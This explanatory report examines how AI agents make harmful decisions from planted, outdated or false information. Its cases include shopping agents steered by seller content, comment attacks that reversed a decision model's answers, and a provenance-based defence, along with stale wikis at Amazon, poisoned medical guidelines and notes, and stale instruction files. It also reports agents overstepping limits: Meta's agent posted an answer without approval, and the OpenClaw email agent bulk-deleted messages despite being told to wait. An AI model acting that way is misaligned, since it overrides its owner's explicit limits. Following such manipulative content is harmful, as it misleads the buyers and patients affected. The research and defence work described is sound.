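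The remedies that Davidson and colleagues propose are untested. They examined the rules of 15 marketplaces, job boards and rental sites. All 15 require sellers to tell the truth about their own offers, but none forbids content designed to steer an AI agent. The researchers recommend adding such a rule and enforcing it with spot checks, because looking up every odd term in every listing would cost too much. They also want developers to test an agent's caution, openness to new information and decisiveness together, since each was harmless by itself. A platform could enforce its rule against the seller who wrote the listing, but not against an unrelated website that hosts the false abstract.

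### The same facts with a different reading

The agents in both of these experiments encountered false information, but Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) used none in *Same Facts, Different Decision*. They studied typed decision models, which return only a probability, a choice from fixed options or a score, so that other software can act on the answer directly. A support desk might use one to decide whether to escalate a ticket. Their main target was Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe. An earlier study had found that injected commands steered only 1.8% of Jev's decisions to the answer the attacker wanted.

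Wang and colleagues write the correct decision as

D* = R(F)

where F is the facts of the case and R is the rule that the question sets. If a comment from an outsider changes neither the facts nor the rule, the correct decision stays the same. A model that was right before the comment and gives a different answer after it must then be wrong. In the café example, F is the evidence about the two grinders and R is the owner's weighting. The stranger who argues for cheapness changes neither, because only the owner can change her priorities, but the agent behaves as if R had changed.

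The experiment used 100 items from each of three public benchmarks: yes-or-no questions about a passage, judgments about a long story, and five-level ratings of film reviews. Jev answered 216 items correctly at the start of the attack. The researchers then added comments, labelled as external, to those items to argue for a wrong answer. A separate language model rejected any comment that added a fact about the case, contradicted the record, gave an order or claimed authority. One review described a film as "best enjoyed by frat boys". After two comments presented the phrase as praise, Jev's rating moved from negative to neutral.

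The comments reversed 75 of the 216 correct decisions, or 34.7%. Asking Jev the same question again with no comment changed 1.4% of its answers, and so did adding a neutral note. A stricter check by another model found no added fact or other violation in 65 of the 75 cases. Counting only those 65 lowers the rate to 30.1%. On five other typed models, the comments reversed 47% to 67% of the correct decisions tested.

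The check for new facts matters because new information can change a decision for the better. An earlier attack on Jev had a higher raw success rate, 56.6%, but 99 of its 125 successes added facts. Those results show that the attack influenced the model, but not that the model ended up wrong.

Jev was most vulnerable on the long stories, where the comments reversed 66% of its correct answers, compared with 22% on the yes-or-no questions and 19% on the film reviews. Questions that call for an overall judgment leave more room for interpretation, so a comment can sway the answer without stating anything false. The study did not test shopping, but "Which grinder is best for my café?" is closer to that kind of question than to one with a fixed rule.

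The attack also had advantages that many outsiders would lack. It used the correct answer and Jev's probabilities, and it could query the model up to 100 times per item, although a success took about 14 queries on average. The human check has a more basic problem, which is that people can apparently agree on whether a comment adds a fact and still disagree about whether it is a good reason to change one's mind. Two annotators read 30 of the successful cases, and in no case did both find a new fact. But when the annotators also judged whether added text should change the correct answer, across cases from this attack and two earlier ones, their agreement was barely better than chance, even after clearer instructions.

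### A defence that ignores outsiders

Wang and colleagues propose a defence called the Provenance Gate, which does not judge whether a comment is honest. It requires the software to label each piece of text by its source. The model makes one decision using all the text, then a second using only the original record and additions from authorised sources. The gate always returns the second decision. If the two differ, text from unauthorised sources must have caused the difference, so the gate blocks the change and reports it.

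An authorised person might also try to change the rule instead of the facts. So when an authorised addition changes the decision, the gate uses the model to classify the addition as a change to the facts or to the rule, and sends apparent rule changes to a human reviewer.

The gate blocked all 75 attacks that had succeeded on Jev. Four sets of written instructions, such as telling the model to treat the comments as unverified opinions, blocked between 41% and 57% of them. When the researchers adapted the attack to each set of instructions, its success fell by only 24% to 38%. They did not need to run an adaptive attack on the gate because it computes its answer without using the outsiders' text.

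For the same reason, the perfect score follows from the design and is weak evidence of how useful the gate is. A better test is how much legitimate information the gate loses. In a small test with 18 records, it accepted every authorised change of fact on Jev but wrongly held back 45.5% of them on the smallest of the other models. It also holds back outsiders' genuine corrections until an authorised person confirms them, and it fails if someone slips unlabelled text into the record. If the model's answer was wrong before anyone commented, the gate returns that wrong answer.

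A support desk with a reliable record of each case could accept those drawbacks, but the café's agent could not, because it would have nothing to score without outsiders' text. The owner could name a testing magazine as an authorised source, but the agent could then consider only grinders the magazine had reviewed.

### Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

An agent would be useless if nothing could persuade it. The café owner wants her agent to respond to a discount, a bad test report or a longer warranty, and sellers are entitled to tell it about them. It is difficult to say which influences are different in kind from these.

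Checking whether content is true does not reliably identify manipulation. It would catch the invented supplement and the fake abstract, but the sentence in the agent advertisement was true, and the comments to Jev stated no new facts. An honest reviewer can also make a false statement by mistake, which harms the buyer without manipulating anyone.

Wang and colleagues treat a change in an agent's decision as legitimate only if an authorised source changed the facts, and they call any other change manipulation. Software can apply this definition easily, but under it, an agent that acts on a stranger's accurate warning about a product recall has been manipulated. That is a reasonable safety rule for some systems, but it isn't what most people mean by "manipulation".

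Qu and colleagues define judgment integrity as the condition that irrelevant additions should leave a decision unchanged. This condition fits flattery and empty praise better than it fits false evidence. Three apparently independent reports that a grinder rarely breaks are relevant, and a sensible person who couldn't check them would probably give them weight too.

Davidson and colleagues distinguish advertising that makes claims the reader can assess and reject from advertising that bypasses assessment by exploiting how the reader processes information. With people, the second kind includes false urgency and the strategic use of colour. The researchers admit that the boundary is not always clear, as in their own experiment. The fake abstract gave the agent a reason it could have assessed, and the agent called it fake when asked, but the abstract worked because it triggered the agent's caution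 about harm.

For a buyer, a more useful test may be whether the owner would still accept the choice if she knew who had written the material behind it and why. A discount passes, because knowing the seller's motive doesn't make the grinder more expensive. Three reports by one author fail. The argument that small cafés should care about price could pass or fail. She might find it convincing and change her priorities, but that is her decision, so the agent should bring her the argument instead of acting on it. The agent can't always apply this test, since it seldom knows who wrote a page. It can at least tell her that it chose grinder B only because of three reports from unfamiliar websites, although the mismatches between explanations and rankings suggest that she shouldn't rely completely on this explanation.

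### Human buyers and identical agents

People fall for fake reviews and clever framing too, and markets still function, so one fair standard is that an agent only has to do better than the person it replaces. Some agents may already meet it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended none of the invented products in 264 attempts, and many human shoppers would probably have done worse. But none of the three studies gave the same tasks to people, so they don't show which agents do better than a human buyer.

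Human buyers differ from one another, but many shopping agents may run the same model. Suppose a false claim has a 10% chance of fooling any one buyer. Among 1,000 people who judge independently, it will fool about 100. Among 1,000 agents that all respond the same way, there is a 10% chance that it will fool all of them and a 90% chance that it will fool none. The average is 100 in both cases, but the agents would all make the mistake at once, so a single false claim could sell out one seller's stock and ruin another seller.

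The average also stops being equal once the attacker can practise. A seller with access to the same model can test claims in private and publish only one that works. Davidson and colleagues stress that this differs from advertising to humans, because an advertiser can simulate an agent's response almost exactly. Wang and colleagues' results support this. When they submitted the 75 successful cases to Jev five more times, 72 produced a wrong decision every time.

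Related models share some weaknesses. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash failed in 31% of all cases, but in 72% (49 of 68) of the cases where Gemini 3.5 Flash failed. Part of this overlap probably arises because some of the planted material persuaded most models. The overlap was far from complete, and success rates differed widely between developers, so checking with another company's model would catch some of these errors.

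Real agents would be less uniform than the 1,000 in the example because they have different instructions, see different search results and remember different things about their users. Their answers also vary from run to run. None of the experiments here put many agents into one market, so the size of the effect is unknown. One advantage of a shared model is that a developer who finds the weakness can correct it for every agent in a single update, which nobody can do for human shoppers. But the developer has to find it first, and each of the 1,000 owners would see only one ordinary purchase, within budget, of a grinder with good reviews.

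## Wrong advice followed by engineers at Amazon and Meta

An AI system can also give harmful advice when nobody has tried to deceive it. In March 2026, the press reported two incidents, one at Amazon's retail business and one at Meta, in which an employee acted on wrong advice from an AI system. In both cases the employee, not the AI system, made the damaging change, apparently with permissions the company had given them, so access controls would not have blocked it.

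### An outdated wiki at Amazon

According to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon's systems then let the mistake affect more than it should have. The word "inferred" suggests that the wiki may not have contained the bad advice, and that the tool may have derived it from a page that was once accurate. Amazon's statement doesn't describe the page, the advice or the change, or identify the outage that followed.

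Amazon was disputing press coverage that began with the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The newspaper had seen a briefing note for a meeting about recent outages, and the note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months, with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which the company had not fully established safeguards. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites the Financial Times as reporting that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

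Amazon says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, that the cause of that incident was "unrelated to AI", and that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. It also says the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon counted a few outages from one week, while the briefing note covered several months. A change can also be AI-assisted without containing any AI-written code, as when an engineer types a command that an AI tool recommended. But without the note or the incident reports, outsiders can't tell how many of the earlier incidents involved AI, or why someone deleted the line.

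Amazon's claim that the cause was unrelated to AI is harder to accept as worded, because by its own account the AI tool's advice led to the mistake. Amazon seems to mean that the underlying fault was in the systems that let one team's mistake spread, which would have been just as dangerous if the engineer had misread the wiki without using the tool. That fault may well explain the size of the outage.

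The best-known outage of that month may have been a different incident. Customers couldn't complete purchases or see prices for nearly six hours, and Amazon attributed this to an erroneous "software code deployment". The headline of Roytburg's article in Fortune links the website's crash to the old wiki, but Amazon's statement does not.

According to the Financial Times, the briefing note required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements and says it updated its internal guidance.

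### An unapproved answer at Meta

The Information first reported the Meta incident, using internal messages and an incident report. A software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question another employee had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), the answer was meant only for the engineer. An employee followed the incorrect advice, and for almost two hours staff could see sensitive company and user data they were not authorised to see. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* gives the duration as over two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

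Meta confirmed the incident and said nobody had mishandled user data. Its spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that the agent had only answered a question. The answer carried a disclaimer that it came from a bot, and Clayton said the employee's reply in the thread showed that they knew this. In Clayton's view, the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the advice had known better or done other checks. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) mentions reports that other security issues made the incident worse, so the bad advice may not fully explain how much data became visible.

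Posting the answer was a compromised decision because the engineer had not approved the post, even though the agent had permission to use the forum. If the answer had stayed private, the engineer could have checked it before anyone else relied on it. None of these reports explains why the answer was wrong. The error may not have come from an outdated document, so only the Amazon incident is a clear example of degraded information.

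Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, told ITPro that the agent needed no privileged access to cause a breach, only a human who trusted its output. An access review would list the agent's own permissions, such as posting on a forum. But the agent could also affect anything its readers had permission to change and would change on its advice.

### How an outdated page passes the checks

Suppose a wiki page from 2024 says engineers can apply a setting to all of a shop's checkout servers at once, because a backup group will take over if anything goes wrong. The shop shut down the backup group in 2025, but nobody updated the page. An engineer asks an AI tool how to apply a setting. The tool finds the wiki page because it closely matches the question, and replies with three clear steps. The engineer follows them, and the checkout stops working.

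The conventional checks would find nothing wrong, as with the refund agent's outdated returns policy. The page is genuine, and the tool and the engineer both have permission to read it. A filter for planted commands would not flag the page, because a colleague wrote the instructions in good faith.

The tool's answer can also hide how old the page is. An engineer who opened the page might notice the date, a dead link or the name of someone who left long ago. The answer may include none of those clues, and it will read just as fluently if the page is wrong. Kwon found that software similarly dropped signs of doubt when it condensed conversations into stored facts.

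### How often models follow outdated documents

Developers often use retrieval to correct a model whose training has gone out of date. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested whether it can also do the opposite and make a model abandon a correct answer. They collected 317 cases from medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms in which the correct answer had changed, and they took both the old and the new answer from official sources. Their main measure was

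P = W / C

where C is the number of questions that a model answers correctly without any document, and W is the number of those that it gets wrong after reading an outdated one. GPT-5.5, for example, got 74 of 83 medical questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, so P was 74/83, or 89%.

Two open models, Qwen and Llama, followed the old document 37% and 30% of the time when they received it without comment. Those rates rose to 75% and 66% when the models were told to follow the document if it conflicted with what they already knew. A company that wants answers based on its own wiki has good reason to give that instruction. Models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so they were good at using documents but much worse at telling which ones still applied.

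Software questions had the lowest rates, between 17% and 35% even with the instruction to follow the document. An internal wiki would probably be riskier than these rates suggest. Models learn about widely used software in training but usually nothing about one company's checkout servers, so they would have no correct answer to check the wiki page against.

Dates on documents made only a small difference to the models' answers. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on 50 of the cases by keeping the document and the question the same and changing only the date on which the model had to answer, so that the document was either still valid or already out of date. When the text also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. An expiry notice on the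 wiki page might have worked, but somebody would have had to add it when the backup servers shut down, and in the example nobody remembered to update the page at all.

A recent date can even make an old document more convincing. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave small models an outdated note alongside the correct current information. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, always ignored a plain outdated note, but followed the note in 94% to 100% of cases under the two settings that made it look most current. These models are far smaller than those companies normally use for such work. Still, many wikis update a page's date whenever someone fixes a typo, even if the rest of the page is years old.

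Sometimes the agent can see that its sources disagree. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, on 40 small software projects in which a file of instructions for agents asked for one convention and all the existing code used another. When asked to add a feature, the agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but mostly followed the file. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

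Xu and Wu attribute this partly to training that protects models against prompt injection by teaching them to rank instructions above tool outputs. The model receives the instruction file as an instruction but reads the code through a tool, so it follows the outdated description. Adding one sentence that gave existing code priority raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. However, the code was the up-to-date source in all 40 projects. If a team had just adopted a new convention and had not yet rewritten its old code, agents following the same sentence would keep using the old convention. Xu and Wu's explanation may not apply to what happened at Amazon, because a page retrieved from a wiki would normally be a tool output too.

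Outdated instructions often do little damage. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) took three outdated instructions from active software projects and had agents fix bugs with the instruction left as it was, corrected or removed. One was a test command that pointed to a folder that had moved. Agents used the old location in 78 of 80 runs. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs, its first check of the repair ran no tests. Across all 732 runs, the agents still fixed the bug nearly every time, usually by searching for the right location after the old one failed. They never corrected the instruction file, so the next agent would run into the same problem.

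These agents recovered because a missing folder is evidence that something is wrong, and they could try again with almost no loss. The checkout servers in the example would accept the new setting without an error, and the first sign of trouble would be customers who couldn't pay.

### Why the person in between did not stop the error

No public account explains why either employee accepted the advice. Automation bias is one plausible reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Experiments on other kinds of work are therefore only a rough guide to these two incidents.

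Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people hard questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then had them discuss five of the questions with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth tested how far people would still rely on it. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. The model persuaded them this often:

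| The model's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, people could not tell a good adviser from a bad one. They mostly began by trusting the model and became more sceptical only when they saw evidence of its mistakes. Engineers get some feedback, because a change either works or fails. But if the tool is usually right, that feedback gives them good reason to trust it. A wiki page that went out of date last month won't affect the tool's record until somebody relies on that page.

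Checking also takes time. If one answer in 50 is wrong and each takes ten minutes to check, an engineer spends more than eight hours for every error caught. Skipping the check could be reasonable when a mistake is easy to undo, but not when it could take down a shop or expose user data. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people can often solve tedious problems if they work carefully alone, but that they seem to use even a wrong AI suggestion as a shortcut instead of doing that work.

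Citing a source can make wrong advice more persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer questions about skin conditions, then showed them an AI system's answers with citations and let them change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. But when physicians were right and the system was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the citations supported the system's answer, and in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

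These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the citations after seeing the answer, so a convincing answer could have influenced both judgments. Still, the physicians were applying a sensible test, not deferring blindly. An outdated wiki page would pass that test because it is genuine and does support the advice. Amazon has not said whether its tool showed the engineer a source.

Expertise seems to help only somewhat. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on judging tutoring decisions, reports that tutors who saw a wrong label from an AI system gave wrong answers 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for members of the public. People who saw no AI suggestions did better. A senior engineer who has to approve a change might therefore miss the same error, especially if they see only the tool's explanation and not the system it describes.

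Another option is to show people the evidence and withhold the AI's conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared ways of presenting an AI fact-checker's work, and only this one helped people when the AI was right without hurting them when it was wrong. At Amazon, that would have meant showing the engineer the wiki page instead of advice based on it, though the engineer would still have had to notice that the page was out of date.

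### Whether a colleague could have given the same advice

According to The Verge, part of Meta's defence was that a human could have posted the same wrong answer. This is true, and people followed old wiki pages long before AI tools could read them. It is also a good reason to limit the damage any single change can do, since that protects against bad advice from anyone. But the agent may still have made a difference.

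The Verge replied that a human might have done more testing and used better judgment before sharing the answer. A colleague who doesn't know the answer can also stay silent, and on a forum most people do. The Meta agent posted its answer though nobody had asked it to. People may also be more willing to follow a machine's advice than a person's. In another of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants relied on language models 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time. But the human advisers were other participants in the study, and engineers may trust an experienced colleague much more.

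The number of answers matters too. Suppose colleagues answer 1,000 questions a month on a forum, 5% of their answers are wrong, and readers act on 60% of the wrong ones. That causes 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 30 mistakes a month. Now suppose an agent answers 5,000 questions a month and is wrong only 2% of the time, but readers act on 80% of its wrong answers. That causes 5,000 × 0.02 × 0.8 = 80 mistakes. Each of the agent's answers is less likely to cause a mistake, but the total is higher because it answers five times as many questions. The company also gets 4,900 correct answers instead of 950, which may be worth the extra mistakes if most of them are minor. To find out whether its agents have made such incidents more likely, Meta would need to know how many answers they post, how many of those are wrong and how often people act on the wrong ones. None of the reports on the incident includes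 those numbers.

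## False statements in medical records

Some medical records contain statements that were never true, such as a drug the patient has never taken or an allergy they don't have. Doctors and software rely on these records because most entries are right and nobody could treat a patient while rechecking every line. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers planted a false statement in a hospital note, a case description or a treatment guideline and measured how often language models accepted it.

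### Hospital notes and Reddit posts

A team from Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, and its collaborators published the largest of these experiments in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026. They gave 20 language models three kinds of text, each containing a false medical claim. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary on HealthManagement.org, describes how they prepared them. Two physicians added one made-up recommendation to each of a set of real discharge notes, which hospitals write when patients go home. Physicians also chose 140 health myths from more than 760 posts on public forums. The third set was 300 short fictional cases, which two physicians checked.

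The team asked the models to identify anything medically incorrect or fabricated. Overall, the models accepted the false claim about 32% of the time. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the rate was almost 47% for the discharge notes and 9% for the Reddit posts. It was also low for the fictional cases. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that several models treated this as ordinary medical guidance.

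Accounts of the study's size differ. Mount Sinai's press release gives nine models and more than a million prompts. The summary on HealthManagement.org and the journal's comment on the study, reproduced in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, both give 20 models and 3.4 million prompts.

Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The gap between notes and posts fits that conclusion but doesn't prove it, because the notes and posts also contained different false claims. The posts contained myths, such as those about the medical use of garlic, that were probably debunked in the models' training data, while the notes contained more ordinary advice, such as avoiding citrus before a laboratory test. To isolate the effect of the source, the researchers would have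 to put the same claim in both.

The team varied the wording of the question while keeping the claim the same, which is a cleaner test of authority. When the user claimed to be a senior clinician who endorsed the recommendation, models accepted more of the false claims in the discharge notes and fictional cases. The endorsement made no real difference to how often they accepted the forum myths. An appeal to popularity cut acceptance from about a third to about an eighth. Models may have learned to reject claims that come with such an obvious attempt at persuasion, but a single line in a discharge note doesn't look like one.

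The worst model accepted 63.6% of the false claims. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) accepted more than 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically stayed below 25%. Models tuned for medicine did consistently worse than general ones. GPT-4o did best, but it dates from 2024, so current models might do better. However, every text contained a false claim, so a model that objected to everything would have got a perfect score. One model appeared very resistant only because it did not answer in the required format.

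### Warnings and altered guidelines

The Mount Sinai study can't show how much a warning helps, because its models already had instructions to look for errors, but two related studies can. The first, *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025), tested six models on 300 fictional cases, each containing one invented detail, such as a laboratory test that doesn't exist. The models treated the detail as real and elaborated on it in 66% of their answers. An instruction designed to prevent this lowered the overall rate to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Making the models' output less random did not significantly help.

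*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on GPT-5, which accepted the invented detail 65% of the time without a warning and 7.67% of the time with one. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o by default but responded much better to the warning, so its safety depended on someone remembering to include it. A hospital would also want to know how often the same warning makes a model reject a real but rare test.

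A model can notice that it has never heard of a test, but a real drug at the wrong dose gives it less to go on, and a missing warning gives it almost nothing. Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, tested such changes on 21 models. For each of 500 fictional patients, a model saw two versions of a guideline excerpt, one authentic and one with a single alteration, and had to choose the more trustworthy. The models chose the altered version in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions. Some alterations were much harder to reject than others:

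| Alteration | Altered version chosen |
|---|---|
| Drug safety warning removed | 61.7% |
| Allergy information removed | 54.9% |
| Statement of who must not have the drug removed | 54.9% |
| Dose changed | 54.2% |
| Command to prefer this version added | 43.8% |
| Invented citation added | 39.3% |
| Version marked as archived | 11.9% |

On the changes most likely to injure someone, the models did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. In two-thirds of their wrong choices, they described the two versions as equivalent. The order of the versions affected their choices more than the content did. They picked the first version 72.7% of the time, and their accuracy was 82.3% when the authentic version came first but 36.7% when it came second. They would therefore usually accept an altered guideline if a search tool ranked it first.

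The figures by type need some caution because they add up to 12,002 decisions, although the experiment had only 10,500 and each altered guideline was supposed to contain one change. The title calls the models "agentic", but they had no tools or memory and made a single choice each time. They were also given the original and altered guidelines side by side, which made the task easier than it would be in a hospital, where an agent might retrieve only the altered one.

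### From a wrong entry to a prescription

Suppose a woman tells her family doctor that penicillin once made her throat swell. An AI scribe, which listens to consultations and drafts the notes, writes "no known drug allergies". The doctor is running late and signs the note.

*One note in three* (2026) counted errors in notes by three AI scribes already on the market. Allergy and medication errors were the largest group, with about 47 distinct errors across 33 consultations. One patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, and the scribe recorded nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a separate evaluation of almost 13,000 sentences, in which Asgari and colleagues found a rate of 1.47% for invented content and 3.45% for omissions, which would include the missing allergy.

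A year later, the woman goes to hospital with pneumonia. An agent that drafts treatment plans looks up her allergies, finds none, and writes a short summary telling the ward that she has pneumonia and no drug allergies. It doesn't mention that the allergy information rests on a single note from a busy morning. The guideline recommends a penicillin for patients who can take it, so the agent proposes amoxicillin. Each step follows sensibly from the one before, but the amoxicillin could kill her if the hospital gives it to her. The proposal is a compromised decision because the doctor in charge would reject it if shown what the woman had said.

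The agent also saves its summary in her record, so the next agent finds two documents that agree. Suppose a doctor who asks an allergic patient about allergies fails to record the allergy 2% of the time. Two doctors who ask separately will both miss it for 1 in 2,500 such patients (0.02 × 0.02). If the second document is a copy of the first, both will be wrong for 1 in 50. An agent that can't tell a copy from an independent record will be far too confident, as the search agents were when three web pages by one author agreed.

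Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, measured how often an unsupported statement carries over into a summary. They used records of 300 hospital stays from before AI-written notes. For each stay, one model reworded a passage in a note, then made a second version that also mentioned, as a possibility, a diagnosis found nowhere else in the record. Another model summarised the stay from each version. When the added diagnosis was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, it appeared in the summary of the second version but not the first in 24.6% of cases, compared with 16.1% for diagnoses that rarely accompany it. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%.

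The summaries almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility and hardly ever turned it into a fact, even though *A prebill control plane for record integrity* lists uncertainty among the details that can disappear when software condenses a record. But the next reader can't tell from the word "possible" who raised the possibility or why. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a doctor writes that a cancer is unlikely to have returned, but mentions it only because the patient keeps asking. A model may treat the note as evidence that the doctors are seriously considering a recurrence. Once a summary has dropped the patient's questions, nobody who reads it can correct the misunderstanding.

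A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged the added diagnosis unsupported in 14. Seven of those 14 diagnoses appeared in the summary, and five of the seven seemed likely to cause unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. Standard scores for summary quality did not detectably change. The sample is small, and the researchers used open models they could run themselves, so the rates may not hold for the products hospitals buy.

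### Why encryption and access logs don't catch it

Encryption keeps strangers from reading the woman's record, but the agent still receives the wrong entry. A digital signature, if the note has one, confirms only that nobody has changed the note since her doctor signed it. The access log shows that a doctor, a scribe and an agent opened her record, each for a legitimate reason. Privacy rules mostly cover who may see her data and what they may do with it, and they clearly allow its use in treating her pneumonia. Privacy laws in the United States and the European Union also let patients ask for corrections, but she would first have to read her record and notice a missing line.

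Hospital ordering software commonly checks each new prescription against the patient's allergy list, but this safeguard would also fail here. It would find no conflict because the list has the same error.

A second model that checked the scribe's note against a recording of the consultation would probably miss the omission. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) cites a study by Fox and colleagues in which models that checked AI-written notes detected added or altered content but did little better than chance on omissions. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, a clinical review, recommends that any AI summary that can alter an allergy entry be linked to the source record and require a clinician's explicit approval. This would help most if the clinician saw the original words, because a doctor who sees only "no known drug allergies" has no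 reason to object.

### Agents that read records and place orders

In all the experiments described so far, models answered questions, compared texts or wrote summaries. They did not treat anyone, and the researchers did not measure harm to patients. According to the journal's comment on the Mount Sinai study, that study did not measure effects on health outcomes.

Ghafouri's experiment is closer to real treatment. Two open models worked as agents on 300 tasks that physicians wrote and 15 that Ghafouri added, using the de-identified records of 100 patients. The agents looked up laboratory results and submitted orders for drugs, tests and referrals to a server that acknowledged the orders but didn't save them. The benchmark's own grader accepted 48% of one agent's runs and 45% of the other's.

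Ghafouri then took correct runs, some by the agents and some scripted, and inserted one error into each, such as a tenfold dose. In 38 of the altered runs, the agent ordered treatment without first doing the required laboratory check, and the benchmark's grader accepted all 38. Six models, including the two that had worked as agents, also judged the runs. When they saw only the final answer, they could not tell a faulty run from a correct one if both had the same answer, and they wrongly flagged more than half of the correct runs. When they could also see the agent's actions and the record's replies, they flagged faulty runs with unchanged answers 81 percentage points more often than the correct versions, and they wrongly flagged 7% of the correct runs.

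This is a good argument for showing a checker both the record and the agent's actions, but the errors in Ghafouri's study were all in the actions, and the study treated the record as correct. If the woman's allergy is missing from the record, a checker that compares the amoxicillin order with the record will find no conflict.

*EHR-RobustGym* (2026) tested agents on unreliable information, though the agents only answered queries. One question asked for a patient's first insulin dose after their potassium passed a certain level, but the record showed no insulin after that point, so the correct answer was that no such dose existed. Across the proprietary and large open models tested, average success fell from 62.2% on clean questions to 37.9% on questions with this or other kinds of noise.

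An agent can also make a wrong decision from a correct record. *PhysicianBench* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 retrieved the right records for a woman with one form of adrenal insufficiency, concluded that she had another form, and recommended a drug that she didn't need and that could raise her blood pressure. None of this evidence shows how often an agent would place a wrong order because of a false entry. The rate could be lower than the question-and-answer tests suggest, because an agent can look up other notes that contradict the entry. It could also be higher, because the agent might never have a reason to look.

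### Errors that doctors inherit

Doctors also act on wrong records. They copied old notes into new ones long before language models existed, and false penicillin allergy labels are common enough that doctors have a term for removing them, "de-labelling". The guideline experiment compared models only with one another. A fair comparison with doctors would give both the same altered notes.

AI-written text in a patient's record may still make later AI summaries less accurate than human-written text does. Liu and colleagues also padded patients' records with either AI-written summaries or the same amount of text copied from human notes, then had a model summarise the whole stay. The copied text did little harm. When AI summaries made up half of the record, another model rated the final summary's accuracy 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than with copied text. The researchers call the overall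 effect modest.

Evidence from working clinics is more favourable to AI. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a tool used in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 2024. The tool made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 of them, and 67 of these recommendations reached the final documentation. But in 118 records, it led the clinician to completely remove a risk that had been in their own first notes. By these counts, the tool fixed more records than it damaged, though the two kinds of error may not have been equally serious. The counts also cover only what was in the documents, not what happened to the patients.

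The woman with pneumonia has one protection that doesn't depend on her record. A nurse will often ask her about allergies before giving the first dose. Her answer would stop the amoxicillin whether a doctor or an agent had chosen it, as long as staff still ask when the screen shows that someone has already checked.

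## An email agent that lost its owner's instruction

An agent can make a harmful decision if it loses its owner's instruction, just as it can if it reads a false entry in a medical record. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent which emails she could delete, and it started deleting them without her approval.

### Yue's account and the agent's

The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on its owner's computer and can operate accounts such as email. Yue described the incident in posts on X, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog with a description of her screenshots. She had told the agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began trashing messages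 in bulk. It labelled one command a "nuclear option" for everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of messages to keep.

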